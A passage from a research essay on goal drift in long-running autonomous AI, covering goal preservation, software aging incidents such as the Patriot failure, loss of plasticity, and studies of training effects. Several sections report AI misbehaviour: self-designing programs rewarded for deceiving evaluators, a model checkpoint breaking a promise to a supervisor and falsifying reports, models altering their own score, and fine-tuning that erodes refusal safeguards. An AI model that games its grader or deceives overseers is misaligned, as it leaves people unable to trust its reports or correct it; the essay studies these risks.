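or about three in a trillion.

Suppose the goal and its explanatory notes fill one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of error every night. A single copy would pick up about eight errors on the first night. If the controller compares three copies and repairs them nightly, the chance that any error gets through in five years is about 4%. With five copies, it falls to about one in seven million. Without nightly repairs, a majority vote among three copies at the end of the five years would get about 80 bits wrong.

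The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but three copies on one disk are lost together if the disk fails. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore recommends keeping copies at distant sites. Voting can also protect calculations if several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common result.

However, Finnveden et al. acknowledge that error correction does not prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. Suppose that in the third year the controller learns to estimate missing wind readings from temperature and pressure, and the estimates are usually good. It begins to count estimated hours as recorded hours, and heats the wind instrument less. Every bit of the stored goal is intact, but the controller now applies the word "record" in a way that the operators might have rejected.

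*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution store a copy of the original AI along with the text, and start it afresh to interpret the text whenever a hard question comes up. The copy will not have drifted, but someone has to brief it on what has happened since, and the briefing can bias its verdict. The institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. If some piece of information kept causing trouble, the institution could avoid it altogether, and in the extreme case could halt technological progress.

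Voting among agents works only if they drift independently. If each of three agents has a 20% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 10%. If one flawed reward makes all three drift together, that chance stays at 20%. The proposal also claims only that lasting stability is feasible, and it assumes an institution with many machines and thorough tests. A single station has few of these resources.

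### Doubts about lasting goals

Tomasik leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard, though he accepts that a capable agent has a strong incentive to preserve its goals. Future AI may consist of many interacting parts with no shared utility function, and its goals would then change whenever the balance between the parts changed. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so without determined efforts at preservation, goals might drift faster in machines than they have in people. He compares stable goals to a hole in a golf course, where a ball that wanders for long enough may fall in and stay, but goals may have changed a great deal before they settle.

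Tomasik also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks designers might be able to keep an AI's values in small, insulated modules with spare copies. Hanson still expects the values to drift, partly because of competition between AIs.

A broader objection is that anything that copies itself will keep mutating, even where near-perfect copying is possible, because each part of a self-copying system benefits if the other parts remain open to change. The obvious reply is that error-correcting codes take few resources and can make copying errors so rare that none is likely to occur. Copies at different stars might still diverge, since no central authority could reach them in time, but copies that remained similar could predict one another well enough to bargain.

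Even if every copy is perfect, an altered goal will spread through the population if the few agents that already have it leave more copies than the others.

### Agents that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) studies programs that design their successors. He starts from the standard biological theory of evolution, including the Price equation, but replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs in which no program recurs. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. People control only a program's fitness, which is how much computing power they give its successors.

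Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than the program that designed it. In the long run, a program's own fitness matters less than how well its descendants do.

The outcome is different if every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then produces only more copies. Harris proves that, if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of programs can reach, and locked copies take over the population. Locking is a very strong form of goal preservation, but the goals that survive are those of the programs that received the most computing power, which need not include the first program.

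Harris also considers a fitness score that is the sum of a reward for real usefulness and a reward for deceiving the evaluators. If a program can maximise both rewards at once, selection under locking drives both to their maximum. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. A system without human contact would have to use automatic tests anyway, and could not rely on people to repair them.

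The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs cannot adapt their designs to what other programs or people do. It also describes a large population over many generations, whereas a controller that replaced itself once a year would go through only five generations and have no rivals. That makes the controller more like the single chain of successors, where nothing ensures that quality is maintained.

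### Which agents the argument covers

The preservation argument applies best to a planner that stores an explicit goal, predicts how a proposed change would affect its later actions, and can refuse it. A network that learns by reinforcement, such as the station's forecaster, meets none of these conditions. It has no reason to resist an update because it doesn't decide whether to be updated.

A language-model agent with fixed weights and an editable memory comes closer to being able to protect its goals. Its instructions state the goal in words, and it can consider what a new note might lead to before storing it. But its behaviour also depends on its weights and, as Tallam's test showed, on what is already in its memory. If a script also updates the agent's weights every night, the agent loses control over much of what it would need to protect.

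The argument therefore does not apply to most present learning agents, and their makers cannot rely on them to keep their own goals stable. A future agent that could examine and veto its own updates might keep its goals stable, but it would protect the goals it had when it gained that ability. If it gained the ability in its third year, it would also protect any goal drift from the first two.

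## Records of software and spacecraft that ran for years

Programs that never learn and have no goals to protect also change when they run for a long time. Engineers have studied this for nearly three decades, and several spacecraft have kept running for years after their planned missions ended. Records from these studies and spacecraft cover far longer runs than any experiment on a learning agent.

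### How software ages

A program can contain a fault for years without any harm. Suppose the Antarctic controller's program sets aside a kilobyte of working memory each time it reads the wind instrument, but fails to release it if the reading is invalid. The fault has no effect until the first invalid reading. Each invalid reading leaves a small error in the running state, a kilobyte that nothing else can use. At 1,000 invalid readings a day, the fault would use only seven megabytes during a week-long test, but it would fill a gigabyte of free memory in about 1,000 days and crash the controller in its third year.

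Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, in *Software Rejuvenation*, describe a simple model of this process. A program starts in a robust state, passes at some random moment into a state in which it still works but can fail, and later fails. If both steps have the same constant rate λ, the failure rate at time t after a restart is

h(t) = λ²t/(1 + λt).

If each step takes 30 days on average (λ = 1/30), the program's daily chance of failing is about 0.1% one day after a restart, 1.7% after 30 days and 2.5% after 90 days. A restart returns the program to the robust state, which resets the risk to zero. If the program were equally likely to fail at any time, planned restarts would not reduce the risk.

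The leak in the example is the most familiar cause of aging. Another is fragmentation, in which free space breaks up into pieces too small to use. A disk or memory with 100 megabytes free in one-megabyte pieces may be unable to hold a two-megabyte block. Rounding errors can add up over millions of calculations. Counters can also overflow. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds goes back to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49.7 days, and a program that relies on it may work correctly until then. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan also list corrupted data and file locks that a program never releases.

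### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours and did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

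The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, the software had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, much as 1/3 does in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), so each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the loss adds up:

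3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

The radar used the predicted position to set a "range gate", the part of the sky where it would look for the missile. According to GAO, the error shifted the gate by 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. After about 20 hours, the missile was outside the gate.

Rounding alone would not have caused this, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer underestimates both times by the same small proportion, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. Skeel reports that when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the result included the whole accumulated error.

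The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, and since the shift grew in proportion to time, that would happen after about 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation, because they assumed that other users did not run the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. (According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army documents show that it had been in Saudi Arabia since the 24th.)

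Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan point out that the warning should have told crews to restart every eight hours, which would have taken less than five minutes a day and kept the shift to about 55 metres. An unattended computer could follow such a rule as easily as a crew could, but somebody would have to work out the interval in advance. The Patriot's designers had little reason to do so because they expected it to run for only a few hours in one place.

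### How often would a restart have helped?

Restarts work only against some kinds of fault. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults discovered in the on-board software of 18 JPL and NASA missions. Bohrbugs are easy to isolate, so testers can find and remove them. Mandelbugs seem to appear at random, and retrying the operation may get past one. Aging-related bugs are Mandelbugs that can make failures more frequent over time, and planned restarts are meant for these.

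Software aging is rare among the best-known failures. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. In 47 the software kept running and produced wrong output, and in the other eight it stopped or produced no output. Prokop and her NASA colleagues judged that a reboot would have cleared the problem in only four cases. Three of those were among the eight, and the fourth was the Patriot failure.

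Two other incidents on the list show how restarts can fail. In 2004 the Mars rover Spirit reset its computer repeatedly because its memory was full, and the resets did not fix the problem. In 2019 reboots shut down the engine of the lunar lander Beresheet during its descent, and the lander crashed.

Four in 55 probably understates the value of restarts, because a fault that goes away after a two-minute reboot rarely becomes a famous incident. The ratings are also subjective. The split between wrong output and no output matters more for an unattended machine. Many computers have a watchdog timer that reboots them if they stop responding, but it would not have triggered in the 47 cases where the software kept running.

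### Deep Impact and IMAGE

NASA launched Deep Impact in January 2005 for a six-month mission to a comet, and it was still working more than eight years later. Lakdawalla (2013) reported in *Deep Impact in trouble* that controllers were by then in contact with it only about once a week. They last heard from it on 8 August 2013 and lost it some time between the 11th and the 14th.

JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) reports that the exact cause of the loss is unknown, but that engineers found a potential problem in how the computer tagged times. This could have made the spacecraft lose control of its orientation, leaving its antennas pointed away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun. Without power, its battery and propulsion system would have frozen. Mike A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, was more definite in National Geographic (2013). He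 compared the fault to the Y2K problem and said that the fault-protection software would misread any date after 11 August 2013, setting off endless reboots.

The date suggests a counter overflow. A 32-bit count of tenths of a second that began at the start of 2000 overflows on 11 August 2013, though the match does not prove that Deep Impact's clock worked this way. If A'Hearn was right, the computer kept rebooting because each restart cleared its running state but left the date later than 11 August. Monitoring the spacecraft for gradual decline would not have helped, because the software would have handled every earlier date correctly. Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by setting the clock forward.

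NASA's IMAGE satellite, launched in March 2000 to study the Earth's magnetic field, stopped transmitting on 18 December 2005 after nearly six years. The *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Report* (2006) found no sign of gradual decline beforehand. The board concluded that a radiation hit had probably tripped the electronic switch that powered the radio. The satellite had software to detect a tripped switch and close it again. But because of a design error, this type of switch still registered as closed after a very brief surge of current tripped it, so the software did not detect the fault.

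The satellite's main computer was also designed to reboot if it received no command for 72 hours. The flight team waited for this, but the radio stayed off. The board thought an eclipse in October 2007 might reset the switch, because losing solar power could lower the voltage enough. IMAGE sent no signal after the eclipse, and NASA declared the mission over.

On 20 January 2018 an amateur astronomer, Scott Tilley, picked up a signal from the IMAGE spacecraft. *Latest Updates from NASA on IMAGE Recovery* (Hatfield, 2018) reports that the battery was fully charged. The power unit was running on its "A side", one of two duplicate sets of electronics, which engineers had believed dead since 2004. NASA took this as evidence that some kind of reboot had occurred but could not establish the cause. An unplanned restart therefore probably brought IMAGE back.

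Of all these machines, IMAGE came closest to running for years without human contact. It was out of contact for 12 years, but it was not a learning system, and nobody knows what its computer did during those years. By the time contact resumed, the types of computer and operating system that NASA had used to control it no longer existed, and engineers had to recreate 12-year-old software before they could try to switch on its instruments. They lost contact again on 24 February. When the signal returned in May, the satellite acknowledged only a small fraction of their commands, and they later lost contact once more.

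Restarts sometimes work as intended. In March 2023, after three weeks of trouble with another NASA spacecraft, IBEX, controllers regained control by resetting its computer from the ground. IBEX was due to reset itself two days later anyway, according to *NASA's IBEX spacecraft bounces back from glitch*.

### Aging in the software that runs language models

The Antarctic controller's planner would need a serving program, which loads a language model and passes requests to it. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, tested whether such programs age. They ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in six set-ups for 36 hours each and tracked about 34 indicators, including memory use, temperature and response time. Four set-ups used an older or a newer version of vLLM, an open-source serving program, either alone or inside Triton, a more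 general server made by NVIDIA. The other two used a plain server written with the PyTorch library, one under heavy load and one under light.

The memory held by the serving program grew in all six. The table extends the measured rates to 30 days and five years, assuming they stay constant.

| Set-up | Growth per hour | After 30 days | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer vLLM, alone | 1.8 KB | 1.3 MB | 79 MB |
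| Newer vLLM in Triton | 5.9 KB | 4.2 MB | 260 MB |
| Older vLLM, alone | 13 KB | 9.4 MB | 570 MB |
| PyTorch, heavy load | 31 KB | 22 MB | 1.4 GB |
| PyTorch, light load | 103 KB | 74 MB | 4.5 GB |
| Older vLLM in Triton | 157 KB | 113 MB | 6.9 GB |

None of this would matter within a month, but the worst case could crash a small computer within five years. Users would have noticed almost nothing during the 36-hour test, because the typical response time rose by about 2% in one set-up and there was no meaningful slowdown in the others. Memory use on the graphics processors showed no significant trend.

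All six set-ups used the same model, yet the fastest leak was nearly 90 times as fast as the slowest. Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that the leak comes from the software around the model. The lightly loaded PyTorch server handled about a quarter as many requests as the busy one but leaked three times as fast, so the leak seems to depend mainly on elapsed time. However, Cotroneo and Cukic ran each set-up only once, and the versions of vLLM differed in more than the age of their engines, so the order of the set-ups is more reliable than the exact rates. Extrapolating those rates to five years would also mean assuming that they hold for more than 1,200 times the length of the test.

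A self-evolving agent may write some of its own tools, and these can age too. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) used Bolt, a tool based on a language model, to generate four small web services: an image converter, a manager for credit card passwords, a process monitor and a program that checks whether other services are online. All four passed their functional tests, but under 50 hours of constant requests the server's memory use rose in every case, by 2 to 38 megabytes an hour. Response times got worse in two services and improved in the other two.

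A later, larger study, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, August 2026), tested four services, each written in JavaScript by Bolt, in Python by ChatGPT and in Rust by Gemini. In 48-hour runs, memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 programs, by 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes an hour. In seven programs, response time and throughput (requests handled per second) also got worse. If memory use kept growing at the same rate, each of the 11 would fill a 16-gigabyte machine within a year and a half.

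The researchers found possible causes in the code. Some programs kept every new record in memory and never deleted any, and the JavaScript image converter could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed. Functional tests do not catch such faults because each request gets the right answer. It is uncertain whether these faults caused the measured growth. The test requests reused a limited set of values, which may have kept the stored records from growing much. The study also measured the memory of the whole server, so other software could account for part of the rise.

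The study also tested three comparable Python programs written by people, and each one's memory use grew faster than that of the generated version. For the image converter, the rates were 8.2 megabytes an hour for the human-written program and 3.7 for the generated one. The human-written programs were not exact equivalents, so the comparison does not show that language models write more durable code.

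The two studies also found different ageing rates for the password manager written in JavaScript, which gained about 38 megabytes an hour in the first and 1.9 in the second. Requests came ten times as often in the first study, which may explain part of the gap, though the generated code may also have differed. For some faults, the number of requests may matter more than the hours since a restart. The Apache web server can allow for this by replacing its processes after a set number of requests.

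### From fixed programs to learning agents

All these faults could occur in the software that runs a learning agent, and some could be mistaken for drift. If the station's clock slowly fell behind, the controller might start heating its instruments at the wrong hours even though its weights and notes had not changed. A restart would help find the cause. If the controller then returned to its baseline behaviour and slowly departed from it again, the likely cause would be in the running state. A change that persisted after the restart would point to the weights, the notes, a damaged file or the surroundings.

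Learning can also cause gradual changes that a short test misses, as the models of slow change showed. Loss of plasticity is especially similar to software aging because it appears only after long training. Unlike a memory leak, these changes remain after an ordinary restart.

The analogy is limited because the Patriot's clock had a known correct value. After 100 hours it should have shown exactly 360,000 seconds, so GAO could give its error to a ten-thousandth of a second. There is no known correct value for the battery level at which the controller should stop heating the wind instrument in its fourth year. If the batteries have worn out, the level chosen at deployment may now be wrong. Restarting a Patriot restores a state that engineers know is correct, but resetting the controller's weights to their original values would also erase anything useful it had learned about its worn equipment.

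These machines also had no goals that could change. Deep Impact may have ended up pointing in the wrong direction, but not because its goals had changed. Records like these can help estimate how long the host software will last without a restart, but they don't provide a rate for goal drift. Even the rate of memory leaks depended so heavily on the set-up that a figure measured on one system would be a poor guide to another.

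## Experiments on agents whose weights keep changing

A network that keeps learning changes its weights with every update, whereas the Patriot battery's program was the same after 100 hours as when the crew switched it on. Researchers have followed small networks through thousands of tasks, and language models through long training runs, to study the effects of these weight changes. Some damage the network's skills, and others alter what an agent pursues or refuses to do.

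### How a network loses old skills

Suppose the Antarctic controller's forecasting network had only one weight, w, whose best value was 1 in summer and 3 in winter. Each nightly update moves w 5% of the way towards the best value for that night's data. After 90 nights of winter,

w = 3 − 2 × 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 2.98,

and 99% of the summer setting has gone. A real network has enough weights to store both settings. But the update depends only on the new data, and it changes any weight that reduces the current error, including weights that the summer forecasts relied on. This is how catastrophic forgetting arises.

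Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new data, or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Without such measures, the station's network would forecast badly every spring until it had relearned the season. That would be only a nuisance as long as the network could still learn, but loss of plasticity takes away that ability.

### Thousands of tasks and a walking robot

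Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained one image-recognition network on a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, provided about half a million possible pairs. Later tasks were therefore no harder on average than earlier ones. For each task the network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones.

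The network got up to 88% of the new images right in early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, and with some settings it did worse. A linear network has no hidden layers and can draw only the simplest distinctions. The step size, which determines how far each update moves the weights, affected when the decline began, but none of the step sizes prevented it.

The researchers also trained a larger network on a single task that grew from five categories of image to 100, five at a time. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. At first the older network did better, because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

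The experiment with the most agent-like system used a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints, known as the ant. The ant earned reward for moving forward and lost some for large movements. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that companies also use to train language models. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

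In a further experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. The simulated ant improved for about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. A reinforcement learner's data change whenever its behaviour does, so it has to learn from changing data even in a constant environment.

The network's units are part of the explanation. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number, and the most common type passes on zero if the sum is negative. If an update pushes a unit's weights so far that its sum is negative for every input, the unit always gives zero and the learning rule no longer changes its weights. In a test with 800 tasks of recognising scrambled handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units became "dead" in this way. The remaining weights also grew larger, which tends to slow learning, and many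 units came to duplicate one another.

Dohare and colleagues reasoned that a new network learns well because it starts with small, varied, random weights, and that training uses up this variety. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing it. (Backpropagation is the standard method of working out how to change each weight.) The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

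uᵢ ← 0.99uᵢ + 0.01 |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's output and the wᵢₖ are the weights on its outgoing connections. From time to time it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit cannot disturb what the network already does. A new unit would then have the lowest score of all, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. Replacement is rare. In the growing task, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates.

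This removed the loss of plasticity in the growing task and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. At constant friction, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when a slight penalty on large weights was added. Such a penalty by itself also kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Several popular training techniques worsened the loss of plasticity, including Adam, the usual method of choosing step sizes in reinforcement learning.

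The more a station's network trains, the sooner it would run into this. Each ImageNet task took 3,000 updates, so the network had made about six million by the 2,000th task. A controller that made one update a night would not complete one task's worth of updates in five years. If it made 3,000 updates on each day's data, it would reach six million in about five and a half years.

### Larger networks and slower change

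Most of these networks were small by present standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) from each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

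Learning the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier, especially for the larger models. Later, every model became slower to learn it. The two smallest began to get worse after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The point of decline roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P⁰·⁸³,

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the fitted curve puts it at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models of about that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, which is consistent with the forecast.

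A station planner that trained on a million tokens a night would see a thousandth of that amount, 1.8 billion, in five years. This suggests that a language model of moderate size would not lose plasticity during the run. The comparison is rough, because the station's data would be far more repetitive than text in eight languages. The loss of plasticity was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it.

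Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, object that most such experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, while the real world usually changes gradually. In one of their tests, a small network had to memorise random labels for images of digits, with a new set of labels for each task. With sudden switches, its accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When the researchers faded out each set of labels and faded in the next over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect, with a minor loss after the 35th task. Using two large steps helped much less.

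Under certain conditions, a network can provably follow a slowly moving solution indefinitely. The error has to rise in every direction around the current solution, like the sides of a bowl, and each change in the task has to be small enough that the network is still inside the bowl afterwards. An abrupt change can leave the network stuck in a worse solution.

This should help a station where autumn turns into winter over several weeks, though a storm can still break a panel in an hour. But slow change does not always protect a network. Dohare and colleagues changed the value of one input at a time in a network with only five hidden units, and the error still grew with all six types of unit they tried. The ant's performance also collapsed, even though its floor never changed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline in their three smallest models even when they mixed all eight languages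 from the start, although in one of them the decline came later than with separate languages.

Continual backpropagation has not worked everywhere. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), it generally failed to improve on ordinary training in simulated robots whose surroundings kept changing. The paper attributes this to forgetting, which injecting new units does nothing to cure. The method also has to suit the network. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) applies it to robots that learn from each observation as it arrives. The score had to be redefined because these networks' units get stuck near their highest or lowest output instead of at zero.

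### How long reinforcement-learning runs collapse

PPO has a safeguard that should have stopped the ant from losing its skill. After each batch of experience, it computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio moves more than a small amount from 1 in the rewarded direction, that example stops changing the weights. Each batch should therefore change the agent's behaviour only slightly.

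In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues investigated why the safeguard fails. They trained PPO agents on six Atari video games and four simulated robots, with standard settings and five runs of each. They tracked how many independent patterns the last hidden layer used to describe what the agent saw. This number eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (each robot was tested with two types of unit). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robots, and did so sooner when the agent trained more times on each batch.

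As the number of patterns falls, the network becomes less able to distinguish between situations, so an update meant for one also changes the agent's actions in many others. The safeguard can stop one example from changing the weights further, but the remaining examples can still change the same weights. In the end, most units in the layer were dead and the agent chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities whatever was on the screen. By then it could no longer recover. The researchers reduced the problem by penalising rapid changes in the inputs to the last layer's units.

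An agent that has collapsed in this way has not acquired a new goal. If the station's controller did the same, it would heat instruments at random, and comparing its behaviour with its baseline would reveal the fault at once. Problems would be harder to detect in the months before the collapse, because the network's internal representations can degrade while its performance still looks normal.

### Which goals survive further training

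An agent can keep its skill but start using it for a different goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then copied the agents and trained each copy on a second goal, which gave them 108 agents with different training histories. Each training stage lasted three million steps.

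The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent faced 276 pairs 100 times each, and some pairs included a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. The researchers gave each object a score based on three-quarters of an agent's results, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

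Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained to find red crosses would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring, although its reward had never distinguished between "red" and "cross". Of all the features, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Earlier work had found that this type of image network favours shape, so other kinds of agent may generalise from different features.

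Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when they were no longer rewarded. An agent trained on one object and then on an entirely different one valued features of both. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it little about the new ones. The order of training can therefore change the agent's final preferences. An agent that learned black crosses and then red crosses would value crosses highly and red only slightly, but if it learned red crosses first, red would keep some of its value.

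A simple calculation shows why an old goal slows the learning of a new one. Suppose the agent approaches an object with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the sum of the values it gives to the object's features. Training changes those values in proportion to p(1 − p). For an agent with no preferences, v = 0 and this product is 0.25. If the agent already gives crosses a value of 3, p is 0.95 and the product is 0.045, so it learns to value red less than a fifth as fast. It already gets the reward by going to crosses, so training has little to correct.

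Brown and Young built a predictive model on the same principle. It simulates how training would change a few values like these. To test it, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. The model predicted the agents' preferences well, even for kinds of training history that they had not used to fit it.

The results are partly reassuring for a lone agent, because goals trained before deployment may survive a long period in which nothing rewards them. But a bad goal that the agent picked up in its first winter may survive too. The agents in the experiments also had only two stages of training, both with goals that people had chosen, and the researchers could list everything each agent had learned from. Nobody could write such a list for the station's controller before the five years were over.

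### Harmless training that weakens safety

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on quite different material can undo some of this. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigated which training examples are responsible. For each of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they measured the size of the gradient, which is the change to the weights that the example calls for. They then trained copies of two models on 3,000 examples each, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the middle in gradient size, or a random selection. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past each model's safeguards afterwards.

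| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on a random selection of examples made the models three to six times as likely to comply with harmful requests, even though none of the examples involved such requests. Examples with the smallest gradients did the least damage, but the models also learned less from them. In a series of four tasks with another model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary training raised the share of harmful requests it complied with to 16.6%, while a filter that kept only examples with mid-sized gradients held it to 6.0%.

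Many of the large gradients came from questions with very short answers. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences has to change a great deal to reply with one word. Bach and colleagues think these changes move the model back towards its state before safety training. They found that the damaged models' outputs had moved in that direction, but the evidence from the weights was weaker. Capping the size of each update did not solve the problem, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the update size.

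The station's logs would consist mostly of terse entries, such as a temperature and a battery level, so a planner that trained on them every night could suffer from the same mismatch. The filter needs no human to select safe examples, so in principle the station could run it alone. But surprising events also tend to produce large gradients, and a controller that discarded them might keep its old dispositions and learn nothing from the first night that its battery froze.

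### Learning what the grader rewards

The toy models of reinforcement learning predicted that varied training would favour agents that seek reward for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four checkpoints that OpenAI gave them from a training run of its o3 model. The run aimed only at capability and included no safety training. During such a run, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's work. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

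To test whether the model was responding to the grader's preferences or the developers', the researchers changed what it believed about them. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model's code matched the grader's supposed preference in both cases, it was responding to the grader. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other reason to prefer either.

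On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those three, the results changed little over the run, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

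In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had been taught about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

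All this evidence comes from a single training run on short tasks, and the increase was uncertain in two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The direction of the change still matters for an agent that keeps learning from an automatic score. The late checkpoint was honest when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and a station's score for complete wind records does not reward honesty.

Ordinary performance measures may not reveal such a change. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes four training games with loopholes, including one in which a model could alter its own score. Models often learned to use the loopholes, and in some cases their results on the intended task stayed the same or improved. The habits carried over to other settings only to a limited extent. In several cases they were harder to remove when learned through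 reinforcement than when learned by imitating another model.

### Can good behaviour be made to last?

Reinforcement can also strengthen good habits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and usefulness, and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It had statistically significant gains on 30 tests and significant declines on three.

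The traits spread beyond the subjects of the conversations. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of whether it cheats at programming. When they used the full range of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, it showed no significant improvement. The gains therefore seem to have come from the reward rather than the subject matter. In this more hopeful version of trait hitchhiking, training for one good trait also strengthens others.

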